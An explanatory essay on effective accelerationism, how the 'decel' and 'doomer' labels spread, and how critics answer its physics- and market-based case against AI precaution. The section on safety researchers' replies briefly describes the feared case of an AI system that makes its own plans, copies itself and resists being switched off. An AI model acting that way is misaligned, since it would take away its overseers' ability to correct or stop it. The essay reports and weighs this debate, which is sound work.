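# Effective accelerationism's attack on precaution and the "decel" label

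## What effective accelerationism is and how "decel" spread

Effective accelerationism, usually written e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a movement whose supporters want technology, especially artificial intelligence, to advance as fast as possible. It began on Twitter in May 2022. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then started Extropic, an AI hardware company. For the movement's first year and a half, the public knew Verdon only as "Beff Jezos", the name on his Twitter account. His co-founder posts under the pseudonym Bayeslord.

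Effective accelerationism has little organisation. Dodds, in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, quotes Malcolm Collins, a leader of the pronatalist movement who looked for allies in it and found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Its supporters agree more reliably on whom they oppose than on why speed matters. The venture capitalist Nick Davidov wants faster growth because it pays for repairing the harm that progress does. Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer, thinks that people who build AI carry out "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe", an idea that Verdon took from the physicist Jeremy England's work on the origin of life.

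One of these is effective altruism (EA), the movement whose name "e/acc" puns on. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Some effective altruists later concluded that preventing global catastrophes should come first, and their donors now fund much of AI safety, the research and advocacy to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. A large part of that research is on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

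E/acc supporters accuse both groups of following the precautionary principle, the rule that a possible grave harm justifies restraint even without proof. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* accepts that description of AI safety and contrasts it with the e/acc view that people learn only by doing. But the description is too broad. Some EA-linked groups do campaign for strict regulation or a pause, but Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, notes that others, such as the foundation Open Philanthropy, fund alignment research at AI companies. The founders of e/acc don't reject alignment work, either. Bayeslord called reliability engineering "valuable work", but added that "we also want the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose."

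### The pause letter and the extinction statement

E/acc was almost a year old when two documents from the spring of 2023 gave the movement something definite to oppose. Its supporters have defined their position against both ever since.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the first open letter in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They did not ask for a pause in other AI research. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked for new systems of auditing, certification, monitoring and regulation. More than a thousand people signed at the start, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque,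 the founder of Stability AI.

The second document is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published in May 2023. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no pause, policy or deadline, so a person could sign it and still think the March letter was a mistake. AI leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, as did senior executives from Google and Microsoft.

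E/acc supporters were struck by who had signed. The New Atlantis draws on the scholar Carlota Perez, who studied how steam, steel, oil and digital communication each entered society. She found a pattern in which technologists see an invention's potential first and promote it while everyone else catches up. Programmers in the 1990s did this when they fought the American export rules that treated cryptographic code as a munition. In 2023, however, some of the people building AI asked for limits on their own work and, in the magazine's view, did so before the technology had done any demonstrable harm. E/acc supporters saw this as timidity, and they aimed the words they coined at colleagues as much as at regulators.

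### From a newsletter to the OpenAI crisis

Verdon's announcement in May 2022 described e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Four pseudonymous authors, including Verdon and Bayeslord, published a newsletter the same month. On 10 July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they called a physics-first account of the philosophy. Newsio's *The techno-optimists and doomsdayers inside Silicon Valley's most dangerous AI debate* (2023) dates the start of the argument between "e/acc" and "decels" to 2021, which is almost certainly wrong because the earliest known e/acc text appeared a year later.

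Few people paid much attention at first, and those who did were often baffled. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, called the founders "absolutely bonkers". Verdon has since admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, many AI developers raised their "p(doom)", slang for the probability a person gives to AI destroying humanity, and e/acc supporters came to call people with a high p(doom) "doomers". Verdon and Bayeslord, still billed as anonymous, debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen. One heading in the episode notes reads "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside", meaning that people who dwell on risk forget to count the benefits they give up. The musician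 Grimes was sympathetic to e/acc but disliked its tone. In a live Twitter discussion in March 2023, the month of the pause letter, she told the founders that they were frightening people at nonprofits into agitating for regulation.

By July 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their Twitter profiles. Hundreds of less famous users did the same, and Santiago Cortés thinks, in *E/acc rising*, that some of them hoped to be grouped with people like Andreessen and Tan. Cortés counts at least seven offshoots of the label and quotes the design and media theorist Ruby Justice Thelot, who says it appeals to people in technology because it lets them claim that they are doing good and that they have "a common enemy". Because the movement has no membership list, it needs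 another way to show who belongs, and a label for supporters works better alongside a label for everyone else.

An early use of "decel" can be dated fairly firmly to the first week of October 2023. *Don't be a decel*, a post by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, appeared the week Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman won the Nobel Prize in Medicine. Smith explains "decel" as derogatory slang that the e/acc community already used, so the word is older than the post, though how much older is unclear.

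About two weeks later, Andreessen published the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", e/acc's most prominent endorsement. It called deaths that a blocked AI system could have prevented "a form of murder". Supporters' language was also becoming more heated. In November, Extropic co-sponsored a rave in San Francisco where supporters danced under a banner reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE". Grimes played there, but said she deeply disagreed with the movement and wanted to perform in "enemy territory".

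On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Some board members had ties to effective altruism, and within hours e/acc supporters blamed "doomers" for the firing. Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, called it "the doomer terrorist opening salvo". Andreessen tweeted "E/acc!", and Lichtenberg (2023) reported that weekend, in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, that he had raged at the "doomer" movement. Verdon predicted that nobody would trust doomers again. Altman was back in charge within days.

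Later evidence fits this reading badly. A person familiar with the board's thinking told Dodds that existential risk had played little part in the decision, and that the directors mainly worried that Altman was gathering power inside the company and escaping their supervision. Former and current staff had also complained of dishonesty. This account comes from one anonymous source with an obvious interest in the board's reputation, but it agrees with other reporting. The people who shouted "doomer" on the first evening had no evidence about the board's motives.

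The crisis still did more than anything before it to spread the vocabulary. According to Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, the phrase "effective accelerationism" entered the mainstream with Altman's removal and return. TechCrunch ran an explainer on "doomers" and "decels" that November, and by mid-December Newsio was reporting that technology circles called the whole debate over the speed of AI "e/acc vs. decels."

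Forbes identified Verdon as Beff Jezos in early December. The magazine had an audio forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver compare recordings of the two voices, and it argued that the disclosure was in the public interest. Verdon, whose account had about 67,000 followers, told Forbes that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that algorithms amplified the persona's intensity. The exposure did no visible harm to the movement. By the end of the month, Verdon had appeared under his own name on Lex Fridman's podcast. Gina Raimondo, then the US Secretary of Commerce, had also warned a defence conference against "effective acceleration", and her slip in the name suggests that the term was still new to Washington.

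### What "decel" means

Supporters apply the word "decel" to people who have little in common. Smith gives the widest definition: a decel is someone who wants to slow technological progress, though most decels would not see themselves that way, and their attitudes and beliefs just end up having that effect. This makes the label very hard to escape, because saying that you favour technology doesn't answer a charge about the effects of your beliefs.

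Other uses of "decel" are more specific. Santiago Cortés defines decels as "de-growthers", supporters of degrowth, the programme of shrinking production and consumption for ecological and social reasons. Verdon makes the same contrast in the slogan "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". Verdon thinks this division has replaced the one between left and right. An informal Twitter poll offers weak support for this, as the e/acc supporters who responded split about evenly between left and right.

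The New Atlantis describes the typical decel, in e/acc's account, as someone who works at a large technology company and collects promotions when they could be making history. Technology workers once pictured the timid person as an outsider with a nine-to-five cubicle job and a bureaucratic mindset. Used this way, the insult is about character and ambition and need not involve AI risk. The New Atlantis observes that some of the industry's critics would agree with it.

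After the OpenAI crisis, the press mostly used "decel" to mean an AI safety advocate, or anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly because of its dangers. People closer to the movement made finer distinctions. Just after the Forbes disclosure, Santiago Cortés still listed three separate groups: doomers, who expect AI to bring a tragic end to humanity, decels, and "safetycels", who want safety to come first. The ending of "safetycel" comes from "incel", internet slang for an involuntarily celibate man, and "decel" probably sounds insulting partly because it echoes the same word.

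It matters which of these a speaker means, because an argument against one kind of decel may not apply to another at all. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, for example, told Roytburg that technology and science have "drastically improved human well-being" and that AI could speed up both research and economic growth, while also posing unprecedented risks. Those views are about as far from degrowth as e/acc is. Open Philanthropy counts as a decel only in the AI safety sense, and the best arguments against degrowth, such as poor countries' need for more energy, do not address its reasons for worrying about AI.

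"Doomer" is a narrower term, since it describes what someone expects to happen but not what they want done about it. The executives who signed the extinction statement, for example, kept building larger models.

### "Doomer" in American politics

The label that reached Washington was "doomer", not "decel". *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported in August 2025 that David Sacks, an investor, co-host of the "All-In" podcast and President Trump's first AI adviser, had joined the debate. In November Sacks went further and blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which effective altruist donors had supposedly built with $1 billion. The sum comes from the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced funding for work on AI's existential risks to a small circle of donors. Her research shows who funded the field, but not that the money created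 the distrust. The effective altruist writer Matthew Adelstein pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the donors' main concern.

On 14 September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, Trump called their warnings part of a "sick conspiracy" and fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Curi and Caputo obtained a memo in which a Trump political adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" (2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*).

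Andreessen is a link between this campaign and the e/acc of 2023, because he used the label then and has since sat on the president's science council. His involvement in both is far from showing that one led to the other. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) attributes Trump's position to Sacks and the investors around the *All-In* podcast, and does not mention e/acc.

The public was not obviously persuaded. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. The poll cannot confirm Forlini's suggestion that such fears have grown since the administration's campaign began, because the fieldwork ran from 13 to 15 September, starting the day before Trump's posts. It is better evidence on whether "doomer" describes a political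 camp. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 60% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of Kamala Harris's voters, and that 44% of the Trump voters wanted AI development to pause.

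## The effective accelerationist case against precaution

The fullest statement of the case is still the 2022 notes by Beff Jezos and bayeslord, who argue from thermodynamics to conclusions about regulation. They start with Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to settle into forms that capture the energy and dissipate it as heat. They use this to explain why life arose and why it copies itself, since two bacteria burn through sugar faster than one. In their account, evolution is a special case of this process and intelligence is a faster version of it, because an animal that recognises patterns can find a new food the same day, while a species takes generations to adapt to one.

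Intelligent creatures form larger units such as companies and states, which Verdon and Bayeslord call "meta-organisms". In a capitalist economy, these units compete for resources, which go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole, although nobody oversees or fully understands the process. Verdon and Bayeslord therefore describe capitalism as a form of intelligence.

Verdon and Bayeslord argue that a system that adapts by trial and selection needs many different things to select from, so a regulator who forbids some of them, or makes everyone proceed in the same approved way, slows the adaptation. They conclude that when a new technology appears, people should let the free market find out what it is good for. They write that trying to hold civilisation in its current state is "a recipe for catastrophic failure".

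Much of this argument would hold even if the physics were wrong, because markets may be good at discovery regardless of thermodynamics. But Verdon goes further than an economist would, using the physics to claim that the universe is already moving toward growth and that people ought to help it along.

### The physics behind "the will of the universe"

According to the notes, the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns more of it into entropy. The word "exponentially" comes from a genuine result, which the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. Take a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, and suppose that it goes through some sequence of changes and gives off an amount of heat q. Physicists measure q in units of kT, roughly the energy of a molecule's random motion at temperature T. Crooks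 compared the probability of the sequence with the probability of the same sequence in reverse:

P(reverse) / P(forward) = e^(−q)

A process that gives off 10 units of heat is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. Everyday processes give off far more, which is why nobody has seen a billiard table cool slightly and set its balls rolling again.

England applied this reasoning to things that copy themselves. Let g be the rate at which a replicator makes copies, and δ the rate at which a copy falls apart into the ingredients that went into it. Then

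ln(g/δ) ≤ q + Δs

where q is the heat released in making one copy and Δs is the change in the system's internal entropy. If q is 10 and Δs is zero, g can be at most e^10 times δ, or about 22,000 times. This is a ceiling. A replicator can't exceed it without giving off more heat, but nothing in the inequality makes a replicator reach it, or makes one appear in the first place. A boiling kettle gives off plenty of heat and produces no new kettles.

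England himself used the result to find limits. In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), he considered an RNA molecule that doubles its numbers in an hour and has a half-life of four years. He calculated that copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10. Because DNA is much more durable, the minimum for copying it would be 16, so DNA could not copy itself through the same reaction at that speed.

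Even as a limit, the inequality may constrain living things very little. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, points out that δ has to refer to the exact reverse of copying, in which the offspring turns back into food, and bacteria don't die that way. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation, and using that death rate as δ gives a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy per division. England estimates that a dividing cell actually produces 330 billion, more than 40 billion times the supposed minimum. Kolchinsky also proves that no replicator can both grow and revert to its ingredients at fixed rates per individual, so g and δ can't both be the growth and death rates that a biologist would measure.

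The argument in the notes requires a stronger result than either of these. Crooks compared a path with its own reverse, but predicting which future is likely requires comparing it with other futures. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2014) attempts that comparison. In its equation, the odds that a driven system ends up in one state rather than another depend on the number of microscopic arrangements each state covers, how easily the system can reach it, how much heat the system gives off on the way, and how much that heat fluctuates. If everything else is equal, the state that dissipates more heat is more likely. Verdon's claim rests on this real finding, but everything else is seldom equal. The paper itself gives "two significant reasons to doubt that it could be at all useful". One is that applying the exact equation would take complete knowledge of how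 the system can change, and anyone who had that could simply run a simulation. The paper then simplifies the equation and argues for a general tendency.

That tendency predicts rather little. In December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Verdon said that living things are favoured because they produce far more heat than a rock of the same mass. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, points out that sunlight ends up as heat whether it falls on bare soil or on a tree, and that Mercury receives about as much solar energy in total as Earth but has no life. The difference depends on chemistry, which enters the equation through terms that nobody can calculate. England's derivation also assumes that something outside the system does work on it. The Sun does this for Earth, but nobody knows of anything that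 does it for the universe as a whole. And if the goal were to maximise entropy, the best use of a bacterium's food would be to throw it into a black hole, which would produce far more entropy than any amount of bacterial growth.

### Whether people ought to follow a physical tendency

Even if the thermodynamic tendency were as strong as Verdon thinks, it wouldn't follow that people should serve it. A reader of the 2022 notes replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" for her body to release its nitrogen and phosphorus to younger living things. The doctor is behaving monstrously even though the ecology is correct. The LessWrong essay also argues that the tendency can't be much of a law if people can choose whether to follow it, since a person who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity.

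Verdon gave two replies in July 2026 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Stephen Hsu. He said that when rationalists ask why he wants to maximise suffering, he answers, "What is suffering?" He argues that pleasure and pain are an organism's rough and biased estimate of its chances of persisting, and that people who maximise pleasure end up with slot machines, drugs and TikTok. He proposes measuring persistence itself instead, by the free energy that a civilisation captures, which astronomers rank on the Kardashev scale. He also compared critics who find this too indifferent to humans with the people who shouted at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe.

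Verdon may well be right about why pain evolved, but it doesn't follow that persistence is what matters and that pain matters only as a sign of danger. A child who needs a painful but perfectly safe operation should still have an anaesthetic. Verdon doesn't keep to this view himself. Soon after asking what suffering is, he said that people can at least avoid causing "unnecessary suffering" on the way to the future, and that he opposes the doomers because their regime would cause a lot of it.

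The second reply, summed up in the slogan "accelerate or die", is that groups that refuse a powerful technology lose out to groups that adopt it, so anyone who wants their family, culture or ideas to last should adopt it too. This is a better argument than trying to derive a duty from physics, because it starts from a wish to survive that nearly everyone has. But it makes speed worthwhile only if speed helps people survive, and the two sides disagree about whether it does in the case of advanced AI.

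### Fisher's theorem and the value of variety

Beff Jezos and bayeslord support their claim that regulation slows progress with the fundamental theorem of natural selection, by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher. They describe the theorem as saying that the change in average fitness is "proportional to the variance in fitness". In the exact version, given in *Host–parasite coevolution*, natural selection raises mean fitness by the additive genetic variance in fitness (broadly, the part that offspring inherit) divided by mean fitness.

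In a simple example, half of a population has a fitness of 1.0, meaning that each member leaves one descendant on average, and the other half has a fitness of 1.2. Offspring have the same fitness as their parents. Mean fitness is 1.10, and each type lies 0.1 from it, so the variance is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Dividing the variance by the mean gives a predicted rise in mean fitness of about 0.009. Counting descendants gives the same answer, because the fitter type grows from 50% to 54.5% of the population, which raises mean fitness to about 1.109. If every member had started at 1.10, the variance would have been zero and selection would have changed nothing, so Verdon and Bayeslord are right that a perfectly uniform system can't improve by selection.

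However, the theorem describes only part of the change in a population's mean fitness. Biologists now mostly accept it as mathematically true in that sense, according to *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*. Fisher himself expected the "deterioration of the environment", including the evolution of rivals and parasites, to cancel much of the gain. *The purpose of adaptation* gives the example of a population in which each individual does better by being selfish. Selection favours the most selfish, their behaviour makes life worse for everyone, and average fitness falls. Something similar could happen among AI companies if each gained customers by skipping safety tests.

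In biology, "fitness" means reproductive success. The closest equivalent for a company is probably growth, and a company can grow without making anyone's life better. Slot machines, for example, do very well in the market, and Verdon uses them as a warning against maximising pleasure.

On Manifold, Hsu suggested to Verdon that we could keep as much variety as possible while reducing the chance of outcomes that go very badly for humans. Verdon answered that we can't do both, because disruptive inventions come from the same unpredictable extremes as disasters. He has a point about rules that require permission for every experiment. But he gave no reason why a narrow rule must have the same effect, and governments have long restricted work on smallpox without bringing medicine to a halt. Natural selection also improves a population only when its failures die out and others survive, so it can't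 correct a failure that kills everybody.

### Nick Land, and the charge that doomers cause doom

The idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence is older than e/acc. A footnote in the 2022 notes credits it to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land treats technology and capitalism as one process, technocapital, in which profits from machines pay for better machines. Verdon and Bayeslord call the end point of the process they describe the "technocapital singularity". Verdon still says "I'm Landian", meaning he believes capitalism is literally equivalent to an AI algorithm.

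In his 1994 essay "Meltdown", Land writes with more relish than regret that nothing human will survive the near future. E/acc supporters share his view of what drives the process but expect people to benefit from it. Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto but insists that the machine serves people. Verdon doesn't think the future has to stay biological, but he expects most humans to prosper by combining with AI. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that customers will shape AI much as people turned wolves into dogs, because companies only run the systems that users find useful.

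This hope needs its own argument, since Land started from much the same mechanism and reached the opposite conclusion. The comparison with dogs is at least an attempt at one. It holds while humans do the choosing and paying, but weakens as AI systems make more of the purchases.

E/acc also takes the term "hyperstition" from Land. It means an idea that becomes true partly because people believe it. Verdon applied it to his own side when he set out to build a movement of "viral optimism", because he thought people who expect a good future are more likely to bring one about. By 2026 he was using it mainly as an accusation, saying on Manifold that if you are obsessed with AI doom, "you're actually more likely to make it ..."

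He offers several ways this might work. People who study dangerous viruses can let one escape, and a company that trains a model to find security flaws has built one that can attack computers. Doomers described human-level AI so vividly that company founders saw a product in it and hired the believers to build it. And people who talk about unplugging machines or bombing data centres could give future machines a motive to fight back.

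The claim about company founders is the most substantial. One of the filmmakers at the interview said that Sam Altman has given some credit to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for arguing that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. If Yudkowsky's warnings helped start the race, that is an important and uncomfortable fact about AI safety, but it is hardly a reason to follow Verdon's advice and stop thinking about the danger. Warnings can also help prevent disasters, as they did when programmers fixed the millennium bug in the late 1990s. Verdon gives warnings himself, which he shouldn't do if describing a disaster makes it more likely. When asked for his nightmare, he said he didn't want to give the doomers ideas, then described a world government that uses a single AI to control what everyone thinks.

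### Arguments that need no physics

Andreessen's manifesto contains almost no thermodynamics, and its case against precaution is easier to assess. He claims that the precautionary principle would have stopped nearly all progress since people first used fire. This is a strong argument against a strict version of the principle, which forbids using a technology until it is proved safe, because no one could have met that standard for fire, electricity or the car. The argument is weaker against the pause letter, whose request was narrow and temporary.

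His best example is nuclear power. He believes that the principle was invented to stop it. This is doubtful, since historians usually trace the principle to West German environmental policy of the 1970s and its concern with air pollution. But he is right that precaution about nuclear power has done harm. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity, mostly through polluted air, and countries that turned away from nuclear plants often burned more coal as a result. Precaution against a frightening risk can leave people exposed to a larger, more familiar one. Verdon and Bayeslord argued along these lines in a debate on Moment of Zen, which included a segment titled "Will we botch AI like we botched nuclear?"

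Andreessen also claims that slowing AI will lead to deaths, which could easily be true. If, for illustration, advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a year's delay would result in 10 million deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive today. Counting only them, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 800. If the reduction were smaller, Andreessen would be right. The argument therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it, and the manifesto doesn't estimate either.

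Verdon refuses to estimate the probability of doom. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to calculate it, and that evolution has made people dwell on frightening futures. Both points are reasonable, but in the same conversation he said that according to the laws of physics the future will be "better and grander statistically". If civilisation is too chaotic for anyone to calculate the chance of doom, it should also be too chaotic for him to predict a better future.

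He also expects market pressure to make AI developers careful without being required to. He predicts that customers will want proof that an AI system is reliable, so independent auditors will appear, and that nobody will invest in something that harms them. Fridman objected that markets are full of bad information and manipulation, and Verdon replied that this is why people need free speech. His argument still leaves out harm to third parties, because customers have a much stronger reason to avoid systems that might harm them than systems that might harm strangers.

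Verdon's most persuasive argument is against central control, and part of it concerns knowledge. A regulator sees a simplified picture of the economy, the information gets worse at each step on its way up, and the situation has changed by the time a rule comes back down. Verdon told Fridman that neither a person nor an AI could run a company of 10,000 employees by taking a report from each of them. Economists since Friedrich Hayek have made a similar case against central planning.

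The other part is about corruption. A single body that controlled AI would attract people who want power, and whoever took it over would have all its power, even if the people who set it up were honest. Verdon said on Manifold that he thinks Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is a good person, but that somebody worse could take over his company. For the same reason, he fears a cartel of large AI companies and the government more than AI itself. He wants open-source models to stay close to the best private ones and a constitutional right to own computing power, described as a "Second Amendment for AI" in the title of an interview that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) introduces.

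The risk of concentrated power counts against some precautionary policies more than others. Permanently stopping all AI progress would require an organization to monitor every large computer on Earth, and Hsu and Verdon are right that such an organization would have frightening power. Audit requirements and accident liability laws don't need one, and a rule against monopoly would spread power out.

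Verdon has come closer to admitting this. He said on Manifold that he used to favour "pure decentralization" but now thinks some balance is necessary. He argued that central authorities receive so little information that they should exert only a little control, as the US Federal Reserve does when it makes one simple choice and leaves the rest to companies. He could accept some AI regulation on that model. But he thinks every current proposal has the wrong scope, and he prefers no regulation for now, "until we figure out" how the technology works. People who favour precaution also believe the technology is poorly understood, but they would delay it for that reason.

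## How AI safety researchers answered

Many of the people whom e/acc supporters call decels want faster progress in almost everything except advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog about AI and thinks it could kill everyone, objected to the word "decel" in December 2023. He put most so-called decels in the top 5% of people for their support of technology. He also wrote that he, Eliezer Yudkowsky and almost everyone else who fears extinction from AI were in the top 1% for their support of nuclear power. Nobody has measured those percentages, but if they are roughly right, these opponents agree with Andreessen about nuclear power, his best example of harmful precaution.

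Lavoipierre (2024), an outside reporter, reached a similar view in *The AI Insiders Who Want the Controversial Technology to Be Developed Faster*. Lavoipierre found that both movements were full of technology workers who had always thought of their field as a force for good, but the two groups disagreed about whether AI might be the first exception in their lifetimes.

AI safety researchers make that exception because an AI system, unlike a power station, could cause harm on purpose. They worry about a system that makes its own plans, copies itself and resists attempts to switch it off, because people might get only one chance to build it safely. They are also less optimistic than Andreessen about the history of technology, which has mostly gone well for the people who had the most of it, but often terribly for other animals and for societies that met better-armed invaders. If AI systems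 came to outthink us, we would be in the same weak position as those animals and societies.

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord guessed that AI had roughly a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. These are personal judgements, but anyone who roughly shares them can welcome nuclear power and new vaccines and still want AI development to slow down.

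Verdon thinks this sets a standard nobody could meet. In a live Twitter conversation transcribed as AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he described safety advocates as wanting to shut AI down until they know it has no chance of doing some hypothetical harm. "Well, you'll never know," he said, because nobody fully understands such complicated systems, or human brains either. That is a good reply to someone who demands certainty, but it doesn't answer Ord, who was worried about a 1 in 10 chance.

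The complaint about the label is fair if "decel" means a supporter of degrowth, but not under Noah Smith's wider definition. E/acc supporters could add that AI matters more than all other technologies combined, so enthusiasm for the others counts for little. Most safety researchers would agree about AI's importance.

### Whether machines should replace people

Yudkowsky said in the same month that he could debate Verdon in theory but didn't know what they would debate, because as far as he could tell, they agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes. Yudkowsky thought a future in which machines had replaced humans would be terrible, and he understood Verdon to think it would be good. Mowshowitz read Verdon the same way, and wrote that Verdon supported things he expected would probably kill everyone.

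The 2022 notes give some grounds for this. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence, and in them Verdon calls himself a post-humanist because he thinks consciousness must move into machines to spread to the stars. The notes also compare people who resist this move to a species that fears its own descendants, and say we would never have evolved if our ancestors had felt that way.

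Yudkowsky also described a position that he could have debated. Someone who held it would predict that AIs of almost any design will care about other minds for their own sake, forbid slavery, and raise any human who asks to the AIs' own level. They would also change course if the prediction turned out to be false. One reader replied that they held almost exactly this view, and rejected the orthogonality thesis, the idea that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal.

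Another reader replied with a thought experiment in which every superintelligent AI is kind. Someone puts one in a simulation and keeps asking it to predict what an AI that only wanted paperclips would do, then builds a machine that carries out each prediction. The machine would behave like a ruthless paperclip maker, although the only mind inside it is kind. If this works, a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but the thought experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce one.

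Other readers thought that Mowshowitz had relied too much on Yudkowsky's account of Verdon instead of on Verdon himself. The 2022 notes say that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning machines that think but experience nothing, because conscious ones will outcompete them. So Verdon does care whether anyone is there to enjoy the future, and he makes a factual prediction that Yudkowsky could dispute. But the notes offer no evidence for it, and even if consciousness helps a mind compete, happiness and kindness may not.

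Verdon's defenders also point to his faith in markets. One of them called e/acc an "alignment by default" philosophy, arguing that a market system would never kill humanity because the economic loss would be huge. Verdon is less direct, but he told his Twitter audience that people already know how to align something smarter than themselves. He described a corporation as a kind of "super brain", since no single person could design an Apple Vision Pro headset, and said that trade keeps corporations useful to everyone else.

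However, corporations have directors who can go to prison, and they need human workers and customers, which advanced AI systems might not. Horses were very useful to the American economy in 1915, when the country had more than 20 million of them. By 1960 only about 3 million were left, not because anyone hated horses, but because tractors and cars had taken over their work and people stopped paying for their feed.

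In his February 2024 debate with the AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy, Verdon said, "I'm not trying to actually replace humans." Lavoipierre thought he didn't sound very committed to preventing it either, since he went on to praise the universe as a beautiful machine and say that e/acc appreciates it in a way that isn't centred on humanity. Both impressions can be correct, because a person can find the replacement of humans acceptable without wanting it.

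Most of his followers probably don't want humanity to be replaced. Mowshowitz estimated that "perhaps roughly 15%" of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorsed the idea. He attributed the figure to surveys, but didn't say how many people had answered or what they were asked, so it is little better than a guess. Lavoipierre found three opinions among supporters: that advanced AI won't be willing or able to harm us, that it might but the rewards are worth the risk, and that it is the next stage of evolution. Matt Fallshaw, an Australian entrepreneur who calls himself a doomer, said that one corner of e/acc imagines much the same future as he does, "and I find it horrifying, and they're OK with it."

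Yudkowsky's argument works against supporters who are indifferent to human survival, but not against those who expect AI to be safe, because they disagree with him about the facts. It is also hard to reconcile with Bayeslord's praise for alignment work, since someone indifferent to human survival would have little reason to care whether AI does what people intend.

### The debates with Verdon

Mowshowitz accused Verdon of dodging serious opponents. By his account, Verdon backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed another debate, Verdon refused and accused Patel of wanting to promote worthless cryptocurrencies. Patel then offered to stream it live without a moderator, so that nobody could edit it unfairly. Verdon still declined, although he had earlier been keen to appear on Patel's podcast.

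This is an opponent's account, and Verdon had not avoided every critic. He and Bayeslord had faced the AI entrepreneur Nathan Labenz on Moment of Zen, and in September 2023 they argued on Twitter with Liron Shapira, who thinks AI will very likely destroy humanity soon. Shapira released the nearly four-hour recording as Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025). He summed up his opponents' view as the belief that doom would be an "illegal exception" to the rule that new technology is always worth accelerating.

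The best-known exchange was with Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture. It lasted almost three hours. ML Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) lists the topics, starting with whether any technology should be banned, followed by leaded petrol, a method for destroying the universe and, later, open-source designs for the F-16 fighter jet.

Leaded petrol is a hard case for someone who trusts markets to reject harmful products. Drivers were happy with it for decades, and governments had to remove it, because it made engines run better and the lead poisoned mostly other people, including children.

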